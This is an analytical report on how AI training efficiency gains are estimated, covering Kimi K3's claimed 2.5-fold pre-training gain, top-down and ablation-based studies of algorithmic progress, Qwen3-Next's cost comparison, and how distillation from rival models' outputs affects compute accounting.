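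The estimate is rough. If attention contributed a factor of 1.0 to 1.25 and residual connections a factor of 1.2 to 1.5, the rest would account for a factor of 1.3 to 2.1. K3's components also differ from the versions Moonshot tested. *Kimi K3, The Manos, The Mythos, The Legendos* (Chen, Choudhari and colleagues, 2026) points out that K3's KDA layers have a larger output gate than those in Kimi Linear. K3's AttnRes is also coarser than the tested version, with eight blocks of up to 12 layers each.

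Multiplying 1.16 by 1.25 is reasonable because Moonshot tested AttnRes on models that already had KDA. Multiplication is harder to justify for the other changes, since two changes may fix the same weakness. If each gives a multiplier of 1.3 alone but the two together give only 1.5, the one added second appears to contribute only about 1.15, so the credit each receives depends on the order of testing. Changes can also depend on each other. For example, Quantile Balancing would help little in a model with only a few experts.

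The small scale of the experiments adds more uncertainty. Extrapolated to K2's compute, Moonshot's fitted curves give a multiplier of 1.00 for KDA and 1.46 for AttnRes. Their product, 1.46, is almost the same as at small scale, but only because one multiplier happens to rise while the other falls by a similar factor, and both extrapolations are unreliable.

The remaining factor of 1.72 could plausibly come from small improvements alone. Six changes that each multiplied efficiency by about 1.095 would be enough, and each would need to lower the loss by only about 0.5%. Data may well account for much of the remainder, since new data helped more than new architecture in Yandex's tests.

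### Efficiency and scale

Moonshot also used more compute to train K3, which does 3.2 times as much arithmetic per training token as K2. Neither the announcement nor the model card gives the number of training tokens, so the table shows three possibilities. Effective compute is the compute K2's methods would have needed to reach the same loss, assuming the 2.5-fold multiplier holds at full scale.

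| K3's training tokens | Training FLOP | Compute relative to K2 | Effective compute relative to K2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15.5 trillion, the same as K2 | 9.7 × 10²⁴ | 3.2 | 8.0 |
| 20 trillion | 1.3 × 10²⁵ | 4.1 | 10.3 |
| 49.5 trillion, the same number per active parameter as K2 | 3.1 × 10²⁵ | 10.2 | 25.5 |

The middle row uses the figure Moonshot's Huang Zhenxin mentioned when describing the company's optimiser, though he did not say it was K3's total.

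Even in the first row, more of the improvement comes from extra compute than from efficiency. With a scaling exponent of 0.054, an eightfold increase in effective compute lowers the loss by about 10.6%. The 3.2-fold increase in actual compute alone would lower it by 6.1%, and the 2.5-fold efficiency gain alone would lower it by 4.8%. If K3 trained on more tokens than K2, extra compute accounts for an even larger share.

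### What the figure leaves out

The 2.5-fold figure describes how quickly validation loss falls in pre-training. Most of K3's best-known scores also depend on the training that followed. According to Neurohive, Moonshot first fine-tuned the model on examples that included agent tasks completed by earlier Kimi models. It then used reinforcement learning to train nine versions of K3, one for each combination of three subject areas and three levels of reasoning effort, and combined them into a single model. As Moonshot used more compute for reinforcement learning, both the scores and the average number of steps in which the model used a tool rose.

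K3 also uses more compute when it answers. Moonshot designed the original K2 mainly as an agent that acts without long reasoning, whereas K3 always reasons before it responds. All of K3's scores on the model card come from its maximum effort setting. An improvement over K2 on these benchmarks therefore reflects longer reasoning and further training as well as a better base model.

Access to tools raises K3's scores a lot on some tests. On Humanity's Last Exam, K3 scores 43.5 without tools and 56.0 with them, a larger gain than its gap to Claude Fable 5 when neither model has tools. On ZeroBench, a set of difficult visual questions, running Python raises K3's score from 23 to 41. The base model is the same in each pair of scores, so pre-training efficiency cannot explain the difference.

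The software that manages an agent's work seems to matter less for K3. K3 scored 67.5 on the programming benchmark DeepSWE with Moonshot's own software and 67.3 with an independent alternative. On BrowseComp, a web research test, condensing the conversation when it grew too long raised K3's score only from 90.4 to 91.2.

### Evidence since the announcement

Independent testing has confirmed that K3 is a strong model. *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works* reports a score of 57 on Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index, compared with 60 for Claude Fable 5, 59 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 51 for the next-best open model, GLM-5.2. These scores are for finished models at maximum reasoning effort, so they are weak evidence of how efficiently the models were trained.

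*The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* confirms from the released files that K3 uses the published mix of attention layers. It notes that Moonshot kept nearly the same proportions as in Kimi Linear while increasing the total parameters 58-fold. This check does not establish how much compute the design saved.

K3.1 Pro, the November update with sparse attention, doesn't settle the matter either. Raschka's notes on it give no new figure for training efficiency. An outside group would need K3's training data to repeat the original measurement, and Moonshot has not released it.

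## What comparisons of compute efficiency between models can show

Without K3's training data, outsiders have to judge its efficiency from finished models. They compare benchmark scores with estimates of training compute to calculate how much less compute newer models need for the same result. This top-down method suggests that AI developers as a group become several times more efficient every year, but it doesn't show which changes caused the gains. Researchers who work bottom-up take a modern model, undo one innovation at a time and retrain it. This separates the causes, but only for the changes they test and at the model sizes they have enough compute to train.

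### Estimating progress from released models

The best-known top-down figure is a threefold gain per year. It comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), which covers models from 2012 to 2023. The researchers took a scaling law that predicts loss from the number of parameters N and training tokens D, and replaced both with effective values that grow with the calendar year Y:

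N_eff = N·exp(α′(Y − Y₀))

D_eff = D·exp(β′(Y − Y₀))

The growth rates α′ and β′ measure how quickly each parameter and each token becomes more effective as methods improve. Because the formula assumes steady exponential growth, it gives an average rate and can't show whether progress came in a few large steps or many small ones.

Applying the same idea to benchmarks is harder, because no single benchmark covers a long period. GPT-2 would score zero on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and so would much better models. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, solved this by putting 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale. Each model m has a capability C_m, and each benchmark b has a difficulty D_b and a slope α_b:

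score(m, b) = σ(α_b (C_m − D_b))

The function σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. If its capability is half a unit above the difficulty and the slope is 2, it scores 73%. Two models that never took the same test can still be compared if other models link their tests. GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 on this scale, and GPT-5 has 2.65.

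The researchers then related capability to training compute F:

C_m = k·ln F + b

Here k is the capability gained from extra compute when the training recipe stays the same, and b (no longer a benchmark) is the capability that compute doesn't explain. They estimated k from three generations of Meta's Llama models, because Meta trained several sizes in each generation with the same recipe. The average was 0.168. Among the most capable models at each date, b rose by 0.297 per year, so the compute needed for a given capability fell each year by a factor of:

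e^(0.297/0.168) ≈ 6

This result is very sensitive to k. The Llama 2 models alone give a fourfold gain per year, and the Llama 3.1 models alone give a twentyfold gain. Ho and colleagues distrust the Llama 3.1 figure but found no strong reason to leave it out, and their full range runs from 1 to 50. Matching GPT-5's capability with GPT-4's methods would have taken about 500 times GPT-4's compute if k is 0.168, 190 times if k is 0.20 and 6,300 times if k is 0.12.

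Estimating k from every model with known compute uses more data but has a different problem. Later models have both more compute and better methods, so the estimated effect of compute includes some of the gains from better methods. Estimated this way, k rises to 0.22 and the annual gain falls to 2.7.

A single capability score also hides specialisation. Claude models do better than the fit predicts on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, and worse on GeoBench, a test of identifying places from images. A developer that concentrates on programming would therefore look more efficient if the index contained more programming tests.

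### Why catching up is faster than moving the frontier

These estimates concern the most capable models. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) instead estimates how quickly other developers can match an existing model with less compute. The paper, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI, combines estimates of training compute with scores on Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks. For each capability level, it tracks over time the least compute that any model had needed to reach that level. The median reduction across levels was 16-fold per year, and a weighted average was about 60-fold.

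The rates at individual levels ranged from about 2 to 30,000. The highest was for the level that xAI's Grok 3 reached first, in February 2025. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached it about a week later with roughly a tenth of the estimated compute, a difference that did not come from a tenfold algorithmic advance during that week. Removing Grok 3 and the largest Llama 3.1 model lowered the weighted average to 44 but left the median at 16. The overall judgement in the MIRI post is about 20, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200.

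| Estimate | Annual gain | Range given |
|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic progress in language models*, loss, 2012–2023 | 3 | – |
| Ho and colleagues, k from Llama models | 6 | 1–50 |
| The same, including known distilled models | 5 | – |
| The same, k from all models | 2.7 | 1.1–6.5 |
| Ho and colleagues, direct comparison at equal capability | 10 (median) | 2–400 |
| MIRI, median of capability levels | 16 | – |
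| MIRI, weighted average | about 60 | – |

Catching up can be faster because followers know that the capability is achievable, can read some of the leader's methods, and can train on text from the leader's model. The leader may also be inefficient. One commenter on the MIRI post argued that matching Grok or Llama, whose developers had used a lot of compute to make up for weaker methods, is easier than matching GPT, Claude or Gemini. For the most capable model, nobody can directly observe how far better methods raised capability at a given compute budget, because that depends on how older methods would have performed with far more compute than anyone gave them.

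Both kinds of estimate count gains from distillation and data as algorithmic. In the equation above, b is the capability that the final training run's compute doesn't explain, so it rises if a developer invents a better attention layer, filters its data more carefully or trains on a stronger model's answers. Ho and colleagues excluded known distilled models from their main estimate, and including them lowered the annual gain only from about 6 to about 5. This is weak evidence that distillation matters little, because developers often don't disclose it and undisclosed cases remain in both samples. MIRI deliberately included distilled models, reasoning that followers will normally use existing models to train new ones.

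Similar rates can also have different causes. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a forum post, compares the threefold figure from 2024 with a fourfold estimate by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and a threefold annual improvement in the cost of running models. The post argues that the similarity is misleading because the first two figures concern training, while the third comes mostly from distillation. Averaging such figures would not give a better measure of architectural progress.

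### Undoing innovations one at a time

Hans Gundlach and colleagues at MIT took the bottom-up approach in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They started from a small modern transformer with 3.6 million parameters, replaced one component at a time with an older version, retuned the learning rate and measured the compute needed to reach a loss of 5.3. The table gives the compute multipliers from the revised version of the paper.

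| Newer method | Older method | Compute multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| RMSNorm before each sublayer | RMSNorm after each sublayer | 1.87 |
| AdamW optimiser | SGD optimiser | 1.67 |
| Rotary position encoding | Sinusoidal encoding | 1.44 |
| SwiGLU activation | GeLU activation | 1.17 |
| RMSNorm | LayerNorm | 1.09 |
| Newer learning-rate schedules | Older schedules | Under 1.05 |

The largest gain came from a change to the residual path. The original transformer rescaled the running sum after every addition, while modern transformers rescale only the copy that each sublayer reads. Moonshot's multipliers of 1.16 for Kimi Delta Attention (KDA) and 1.25 for Attention Residuals would both fall in the middle of the table, which makes them respectable but not unusual gains for single changes.

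The combined gain from several design changes was smaller than the product of their separate gains. Gundlach and colleagues also built a "Retro" transformer with older versions of four components: the activation function, normalisation, position encoding and learning-rate schedule. Multiplying the separate gains suggested that the modern design would be 3.55 times as efficient as this one. The fitted curves showed a factor of only 1.33, although individual training runs gave 2.7. When the researchers compared the modern design with LSTM networks, which preceded transformers, the separate gains multiplied to 21.7 but the measured total was 7.9.

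Their explanation is that components are designed to work together. Putting a Model T engine into a modern car would probably make the car slower than a real Model T, so swapping in one old part at a time exaggerates the value of each new part. Ablations that remove components from a finished design such as K3 may exaggerate the value of those components in the same way. Moonshot's main tests of KDA and Attention Residuals are less prone to this problem because the company added each of them to an older design.

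The researchers also compared their multipliers with earlier ones. Papers that introduced a method generally reported larger gains from it than later papers that used it as one of several baselines. Moonshot's two multipliers come from the papers that introduced its designs, so there is reason to expect somewhat lower estimates from later papers, although other groups have found similar gains for related designs.

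### Gains that grow with scale

The measured total gain is 7.9-fold, far short of the 22,000-fold gain that the 2024 top-down study implies for 2012 to 2023. Other papers estimate gains of 2-fold from mixture of experts, 3-fold from better datasets and 1.6-fold from better tokenizers. Multiplying the measured total by these estimates raises it to only 76-fold.

Most of the difference could come from scale. Gundlach and colleagues trained transformers with 1.6 to 29 million parameters and LSTMs of similar size, and fitted a scaling law to each after subtracting a floor of 1.9 from the loss. The exponent was 0.093 for the modern transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM. With different exponents, the multiplier m grows with compute C:

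m ∝ C^(0.093/0.067 − 1) = C^0.39

Each tenfold increase in compute therefore makes the transformer's advantage about 2.4 times as large. Extrapolated to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, the compute budget that the paper uses for 2023, the estimated gain over LSTMs breaks down as follows:

| Change | Multiplier | Share of the logarithm |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer | 352 | 72% |
| Better balance of model size and data | 3.7 | 16% |
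| Changes that don't depend on scale | 2.6 | 12% |
| Total | about 3,360 | 100% |

The two changes whose value grows with scale account for 88% of the gain on a logarithmic scale. The 22,000-fold estimate is 6.5 times as large as this gain, and the difference could come from data, tokenizers, other untested innovations or errors in either estimate.

The total is very uncertain. The largest experiment used roughly 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, so the extrapolation covers a factor of about 65,000 in compute. Changing the gap between the two exponents by up to 25% in either direction, while keeping the measured loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP fixed, gives totals ranging from 485 to almost 36,000. The total in the first version of the paper was 6,930. The conclusion that a few changes dominate at large scale is much more robust than the total itself.

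Scale dependence also makes the measured rate of progress depend on the reference model. Suppose developers train the same mixture-of-experts design every year with more compute. The design stays about twice as compute-efficient as an ordinary transformer with the same scaling exponent, so measured progress is zero. Its advantage over an LSTM grows by about 63% a year, because the LSTM falls further behind as compute increases.

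The choice of target has a similar effect. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* points out that Hernandez and Brown's 44-fold gain in image recognition depends on the accuracy they chose. The early models could have reached an easier target quickly with extra compute, which would have made better algorithms seem less important. They might have needed an almost unlimited amount of compute to reach a harder one.

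### What this implies for newer designs

Gundlach and colleagues did not test linear attention, Attention Residuals or any other innovation from after 2023, and they took their figure for mixture of experts from other papers. They also trained on sequences of only 128 tokens. At that length, a KDA layer in K3 would take more arithmetic than full attention, so a similar experiment could not have shown KDA's main saving.

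Their results suggest that a new design would need a noticeably steeper scaling curve to matter as much as the move from LSTMs to transformers. Moonshot's fits don't show one. The multiplier scales as C^(−0.017) for KDA and C^0.0175 for Attention Residuals. In magnitude, both exponents are less than a twentieth of the 0.39 for transformers over LSTMs. The comparison is rough because Moonshot did not subtract a floor from the loss, but the fitting method alone is unlikely to explain a difference that large.

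A design whose advantage grows with scale may show only a small gain in small experiments. At 10¹⁵ FLOP, all the changes since the LSTM together multiplied compute efficiency by only 7.9. A small measured gain for Attention Residuals therefore doesn't rule out a larger one at K3's scale, though nobody has demonstrated one.

Data is the biggest omission in the MIT experiments. Gundlach and colleagues trained every model on the same web text, because losses on different datasets aren't comparable. Patel and Han (*Pretraining progress is mostly data*, 2026) tested data and model design together, using model recipes from GPT-2 to OLMo-2 and datasets from 2019 to 2025. The early dataset, OpenWebText, had about 9 billion tokens from pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. Newer datasets draw on the whole web, and their makers train classifiers to select the text that most improves a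 model.

Patel and Han credit most of the measured progress to data, but they call it naive to conclude that work on models mattered much less. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* also suggests that data quality may explain most of what researchers have labelled algorithmic progress. If so, top-down rates of 6-fold or 16-fold a year are poor evidence of how much new attention layers contribute.

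### The tenfold saving claimed for Qwen3-Next

Readers of a launch post by Alibaba's Qwen team could easily credit a new attention design with savings that came from elsewhere. Qwen3-Next, released in September 2025, is a hybrid with Gated DeltaNet in three quarters of its layers. According to Alibaba Cloud's *Qwen3-Next*, the base model performs as well as the older Qwen3-32B or slightly better, and training it took 9.3% as many GPU hours. The post lists hybrid attention first among the model's improvements.

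The models differ in much more than attention:

| | Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-30B-A3B | Qwen3-Next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | 32 billion | 30 billion | 80 billion |
| Active parameters | 32 billion | 3 billion | 3 billion |
| Experts chosen per token | No experts | 8 of 128 | 10 of 512 |
| Attention | Full | Full | Three quarters Gated DeltaNet |
| GPU hours (Qwen3-32B = 100) | 100 | More than 11.6 | 9.3 |

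Qwen3-32B uses all its parameters for every token, while Qwen3-Next uses about 3 billion. By the 6ND formula, this alone cuts the arithmetic per token to 3/32, or 9.4%, which is almost exactly the claimed cost. The team also trained Qwen3-Next on 15 trillion tokens sampled from the 36-trillion-token Qwen3 corpus. If Qwen3-32B trained on the whole corpus, the FLOP count would fall to 3.9% of the original:

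Qwen3-32B: 6 × 32 billion × 36 trillion ≈ 6.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP

Qwen3-Next: 6 × 3 billion × 15 trillion ≈ 2.7 × 10²³ FLOP

In that case, the new model must have used its GPUs less efficiently, because GPU hours fell by only a factor of 11 while FLOP fell by a factor of 26. Sparse models often do, because they require extra communication between chips. Either way, attention need not have contributed to the saving.

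Qwen3-30B-A3B is a better baseline for Qwen3-Next because it also has about 3 billion active parameters but uses full attention. Alibaba Cloud reports that Qwen3-Next needed less than 80% of the GPU hours used to train Qwen3-30B-A3B. If the true figure was just under 80%, Qwen3-32B took about 8.6 times as much compute to train as this older sparse model. That is roughly 90% of the full 10.8-fold saving on a logarithmic scale. The remaining factor of about 1.25 includes the effects of hybrid attention, fewer training tokens and every other change.

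Qwen3-Next also clearly outperforms Qwen3-30B-A3B, so it is real progress. But it has nearly three times as many total parameters, and the Qwen team found that adding experts while keeping the number of active ones fixed steadily lowered the loss. The team says a three-to-one mix of Gated DeltaNet and full attention consistently beat either one alone in its own experiments. This result is better evidence about attention than the comparison with Qwen3-32B, though the post gives no compute multiplier for the mix.

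The older model is also a weak baseline for training efficiency, which makes almost any new design look better. At 36 trillion tokens, Qwen3-32B would have had more than 1,100 tokens per parameter. Developers train small models for that long to make them good for their size and cheap to run, but a larger model trained on less text would reach the same loss with less compute. By the published Chinchilla scaling law, which Gundlach and colleagues also use, the best balance of model size and training text would have needed about a third less compute.

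### What scores and compute estimates leave out

Developers of closed models rarely publish their training compute, so the most capable systems are often missing from top-down comparisons. OpenAI's o1 might have reached Grok 3's level first and with less compute, but MIRI excluded it from its analysis because there was no reliable estimate of its compute. Starting from Grok 3 instead made later progress look faster.

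For the models that do appear, the compute figure usually covers only pre-training. MIRI's researcher believes that post-training added less than 10% to compute for the vast majority of models in the sample, but names Grok 4 as an exception. SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science* claims that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o, and that 18 months of gains came from post-training and more reinforcement learning. The analysis includes no confirmation from OpenAI. If the claim is right, a chart of scores against pre-training compute would show a large gain in efficiency even though pre-training had not changed.

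These comparisons also omit the compute used to generate synthetic training text. Ho and colleagues note that many recent models were probably trained on such text, and that nobody outside the companies knows how much of it was used.

Newer models also use more compute when they answer, and MIRI used each model's score at its highest reasoning effort. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the move to reasoning models improved capability about as much as a tenfold increase in pre-training compute. The trend in Ho and colleagues' capability scores is consistent with this. Scores began rising roughly twice as fast around April 2024, and every model that advanced the frontier after October 2024 was a reasoning model.

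Finally, developers can train models for the benchmarks. Later models are more likely to have been trained on tasks like those in the index, and test questions may have leaked into their training text. A higher score can then reflect familiarity with the test more than general ability.

Because of these gaps, the data fit several explanations equally well, which statisticians call an identification problem. Suppose an older model scores 50 on an index after 10²⁵ FLOP of pre-training, and a newer one scores 50 after 10²⁴. The table shows four invented histories that would each produce this tenfold difference in compute.

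| Main cause | Architecture | Data | Teacher's outputs | Reinforcement learning and reasoning | Main uncounted compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New architecture | 5 | 2 | 1 | 1 | Little |
| Better data | 1.25 | 4 | 1 | 2 | Writing and filtering text |
| Distillation | 1.25 | 1 | 4 | 2 | Training and running the teacher |
| Longer reasoning | 1.25 | 2 | 1 | 4 | Reinforcement learning and longer answers |

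The factors in each row multiply to ten. An outside observer sees only that product, so architecture could have contributed a factor of 5 or 1.25. Adding more released models to the chart doesn't help if their developers changed all four factors at once, which they usually do. Only a comparison that changes one factor and keeps the others fixed can separate their contributions.

### What the comparisons can still establish

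Top-down rates measure how quickly the compute needed to reproduce a capability falls. A policymaker needs that rate to estimate when a small company could train a model as capable as today's best, whether the gains come from data, distillation, architecture or some combination of them.

These comparisons also show whether a claimed gain is unusual. K3's claimed 2.5-fold gain in pre-training efficiency came about a year after K2, and the threefold annual rate from the 2024 study predates both KDA and Attention Residuals. The size of the gain alone therefore doesn't show that K3's architecture is exceptional. But K2 was a strong recent model, and improving on a good baseline is harder than improving on the older ones used to estimate the historical rate, so the claim may be more impressive than comparing the two rates suggests.

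Comparing developers who made similar progress with different attention designs is another way to check whether those designs explain the gains. The clearest case in the MIRI post compares two Qwen models. Qwen2.5-72B took about 8.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. About seven and a half months later, Qwen3-30B-A3B surpassed it in reasoning mode after 7.8 × 10²³ FLOP, one-eleventh as much. The base models were about equally capable. Both models used full attention, so an 11-fold gain was possible without linear attention.

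Most of the saving came from using about 22 times fewer active parameters, though training on twice as many tokens offset part of it. The new model wrote about 60 million tokens to complete the Intelligence Index, compared with 8.5 million for the old one. MIRI estimates that running the tests therefore cost about $38 instead of $3.40, even though the new model took much less compute to train.

Comparisons between companies are less informative so far. GPT-5 came out a month after Grok 4 and performed about as well, and Ho and colleagues estimate that it used about a fifth of the training compute. But neither company has published its attention design, so we can't tell from this comparison whether attention contributed to the difference in compute.

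A more systematic approach would compare how much efficiency improved over time at developers that adopted KDA and at those that did not. Several developers have adopted it, while MiniMax went back to full attention with M2. If efficiency improved sixfold in a year among adopters and fivefold among the others, the ratio would suggest that KDA multiplied efficiency by 1.2. This assumes that the two groups would otherwise have improved at the same rate, which is doubtful if early adopters of new layers also have better data or more staff.

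The compute estimates are also too rough to reveal a small effect. Each pair of developers requires four estimates, one each for the old and new models at both companies. If each estimate is typically wrong by a factor of two and the errors are independent, detecting a multiplier of 1.25 at two standard errors would take about 150 pairs, while detecting a multiplier of 5 would take three.

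## How distillation can raise capability without raising measured compute

When a company distills a rival's model into its own, comparisons of released models leave out the compute the rival used to build that teacher. How much ability distillation can transfer between companies depends on what the teacher provides, which can range from the probability of every possible next token to a score out of ten for an answer.

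### What a teacher can provide

In its original, technical sense, distillation trains a student model to match the probabilities that the teacher gives to every possible next token. Ordinary training uses only the token that actually comes next. Suppose a text begins "The capital of Australia is" and only three words could follow. The teacher gives Canberra 90%, Sydney 9% and Tuesday 1%. One student gives them 60%, 30% and 10%, and another gives them 60%, 10% and 30%. If the next word is Canberra, ordinary training penalises both students equally. Distillation uses a different loss, where p(a) is the teacher's probability for token a and q(a) is the student's:

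Loss = −Σ_a p(a)·ln q(a)

This comes to 0.59 for the first student and 0.68 for the second, so training also teaches the second student that Sydney is a more likely word than Tuesday. But the method needs the teacher's probabilities. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* points out that companies selling access to their models through an API, an interface for other software, don't expose them.

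The other forms work with text alone. A developer can send the teacher questions, collect its answers and fine-tune the student to predict them token by token. Fine-tuning on reasoning traces works the same way, but the text also includes the intermediate steps a reasoning model writes before its answer. Companies often hide these traces, so an outsider has to reconstruct them. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes users prompting Claude to write out, step by step, the reasoning behind an answer it had already completed.

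A teacher can also help with reinforcement learning by grading the student's attempts or writing new tasks. A grade from 1 to 10 carries at most 3.3 bits of information about an attempt that may run to thousands of tokens. Grading also takes many requests. If the student makes 16 attempts at each task, 150,000 requests are enough to grade one set of attempts for fewer than 10,000 tasks. A good task is more valuable than a grade because the developer can reuse it. The researcher Nathan Lambert writes in *How distillation is used today* that prompts are now often the hardest part of a fine-tuning set to obtain.

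### Counting the teacher's compute

Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, give a formula for the compute used in distillation:

C ≈ 3·F(N_S)·D_S + F(N_T)·(a·D_S + 3b·D_T)

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens, with S for the student and T for the teacher. F(N), the number of operations in a forward pass for one token, is about 2N, so the first term is the usual 6ND for the student. Setting a to 1 adds the compute for running the teacher on the student's training text, and setting b to 1 adds the compute for training the teacher. Published compute figures normally exclude both (a = b = 0).

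DeepSeek's R1, a reasoning model released in January 2025, shows how much this choice matters. DeepSeek fine-tuned several smaller models on R1's outputs, using about 800,000 examples for the Qwen2.5 students, according to *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026). Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) puts the examples at about 5,000 tokens each, or 4 billion tokens in total, and R1's training compute at 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. For the student with 32 billion parameters, the formula then gives:

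| Compute counted | FLOP |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning the student | 7.7 × 10²⁰ |
| Fine-tuning, plus running R1 to write the examples | 1.1 × 10²¹ |
| Both of these, plus training R1 | 4.0 × 10²⁴ |

Training the student's base model took about 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, assuming 18 trillion pre-training tokens. Fine-tuning it on R1's outputs added only 0.02%, while counting all of R1's training compute would more than double the total. Attributing all of that compute to one student would be excessive, because R1 was also a product and was used to train other students.

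Epoch AI describes this as matching R1's probabilities, but Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026) describes it as fine-tuning on R1's text. If Hugging Face is right, an outside company could similarly distill any model whose traces it can obtain.

Busbridge and colleagues also tested whether distillation saves compute overall. They trained models with 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters on up to 512 billion tokens, and had students match their teachers' probabilities during pre-training. Distillation was more efficient than ordinary training only if the student's own compute stayed below a threshold that rose with its size, and the teacher either already existed or would have other uses. When they counted the compute used to train the teacher, the best distilled student always had a higher loss than a model trained normally with the same total compute.

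In these experiments, distillation therefore saved compute only for a developer who didn't have to supply all the compute for the teacher. The results may not apply to distillation from reasoning traces, because the students learned from web text, which doesn't directly teach the skills a reasoning model gains from reinforcement learning.

### Distillation compared with direct reinforcement learning

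DeepSeek tested whether a smaller model could gain as much from its own reinforcement learning as from R1's outputs. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) compares two models built from the same base, Qwen2.5-32B:

| Test | Direct reinforcement learning | Distilled from R1 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 47.0 | 72.6 |
| MATH-500 | 91.6 | 94.3 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 55.0 | 62.1 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 40.2 | 57.2 |
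| Mean | 58.5 | 71.6 |

Architecture and pre-training can't explain the 13-point difference, because they are the same for the models. An outsider who divided benchmark scores by pre-training compute would still conclude that the distilled model was more efficient.

DeepSeek's comparison partly reflected the quality of its reinforcement learning. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares the R1-distilled model with one trained from the same base using DAPO, a newer reinforcement-learning recipe. The DAPO model averaged 93.6% on three mathematics benchmarks, compared with 91.4% for the distilled model. But this comparison excludes AIME, where distillation had its largest lead, and both models scored above 90% on every test it used. A third model from the same base, trained with another reinforcement-learning recipe, SimpleRL-Zoo, averaged only 85.1%,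 possibly because its training questions were too easy.

Smaller students learned less from R1. R1 itself scored 79.8% on AIME, while its students scored 72.6% with 32 billion parameters, 55.5% with 7 billion and 28.9% with 1.5 billion.

Using the same family of models, Epoch AI estimates that distillation cut the pre-training compute needed for a given score several-fold on GPQA and by multiple orders of magnitude on MATH. The gap between the two tests is a reason not to treat either figure as a general compute multiplier. For broad capability, Epoch AI tentatively suggests a several-fold gain, based partly on Olmo 3, an open model that beat comparable models while using a sixth as many training tokens. That sixfold saving is an upper bound on distillation's effect because distillation was only one part of Olmo 3's training.

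### Answers or reasoning traces

In *Scale or Reason?*, Boizard, Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of adding reasoning traces to the answers used to train student models. They had one teacher, Qwen3-235B-A22B, respond to every prompt twice, once with its reasoning mode on and once with it off. They then trained students of five sizes, from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, on one set of responses or the other.

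With 1.3 million general prompts, training on traces instead of answers raised the 14-billion-parameter student's score on open-ended mathematics from 53.6 to 74.7. A 3-billion-parameter student trained on traces scored 55.4, slightly more than the 14-billion-parameter student trained on answers. Traces didn't always help the smallest student, whose score on general multiple-choice questions fell from 49.6 to 43.5.

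Traces are also 5 to 20 times as long as plain answers, so training on them takes more compute. When the researchers compared students at equal compute, a larger model trained on answers usually did at least as well as a smaller one trained on traces. On general multiple-choice questions, for example, a 7-billion-parameter student trained on answers used a fifth of the training compute to match a 3-billion-parameter student trained on traces. Traces were competitive mainly on open-ended tasks and in students with at least 7 billion parameters. Even there, students trained first on answers and then on traces got most of the benefit when traces made up only 25 to 50% of the examples.

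The extra training compute matters less to a frontier developer, because fine-tuning is a small share of its total compute. But a model trained to write long traces also uses more compute for every answer.

A smaller, more focused set of traces can be enough for a narrow skill. Students with at least 3 billion parameters did better in mathematics when trained on 300,000 mathematical traces than when trained on the 1.3 million general ones. However, the small students trained on mathematical traces scored much lower on general tasks.

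### Why imitation seemed to fail in 2023

Early experiments were much less encouraging. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023) found that open models trained on a proprietary model's outputs improved in style and in following instructions, but fell short in factual accuracy, coding and problem solving. Human raters had trouble noticing these weaknesses. The researchers concluded that companies could protect their lead by pre-training powerful base models.

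Since then, developers have begun copying teacher models' reasoning as well as their answers, and they copy much more text. RLHF Book's *Lecture 7* lists about 10 million tokens for Stanford Alpaca, a fine-tuning set from 2023, and about 10 billion for OpenThoughts 3, a reasoning set from 2025. The number of prompts rose from 52,000 to 1.2 million, and the average length from roughly 190 tokens to 8,300. Much of the added length is reasoning that earlier sets left out, so student models can learn the method as well as the conclusion. Stronger base models probably help too, because they already have more of the knowledge that the reasoning relies on.

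The 2023 warning about factual knowledge still seems sound. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI's "mini" models, which it describes as distilled from larger ones, often do worse on tests that require a lot of recall.

### How much 3.4 million exchanges could contribute

In February 2026, Anthropic attributed 3.4 million exchanges with Claude to Moonshot but didn't give their length. At an assumed 5,000 tokens each, they would total 17 billion tokens. Interconnects assumes 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, which is plausible for agent tasks. The table compares the resulting totals with the 15.5 trillion tokens used to pre-train *Kimi K2* and the 20 billion in Olmo 3's fine-tuning set.

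| Assumed tokens per exchange | Total tokens | Share of K2's pre-training tokens | Size relative to Olmo 3's fine-tuning set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 17 billion | 0.11% | 0.85 |
| 10,000 | 34 billion | 0.22% | 1.7 |
| 25,000 | 85 billion | 0.55% | 4.3 |

Even the lowest total is about four times the size of the dataset used to train R1's student models to reason. Training on this much data after pre-training could strongly influence how a model plans, uses tools and writes code. Training K3 on 17 billion tokens would take about 1.1 × 10²² FLOP, or 0.1% of its pre-training compute if it was pre-trained on as many tokens as K2.

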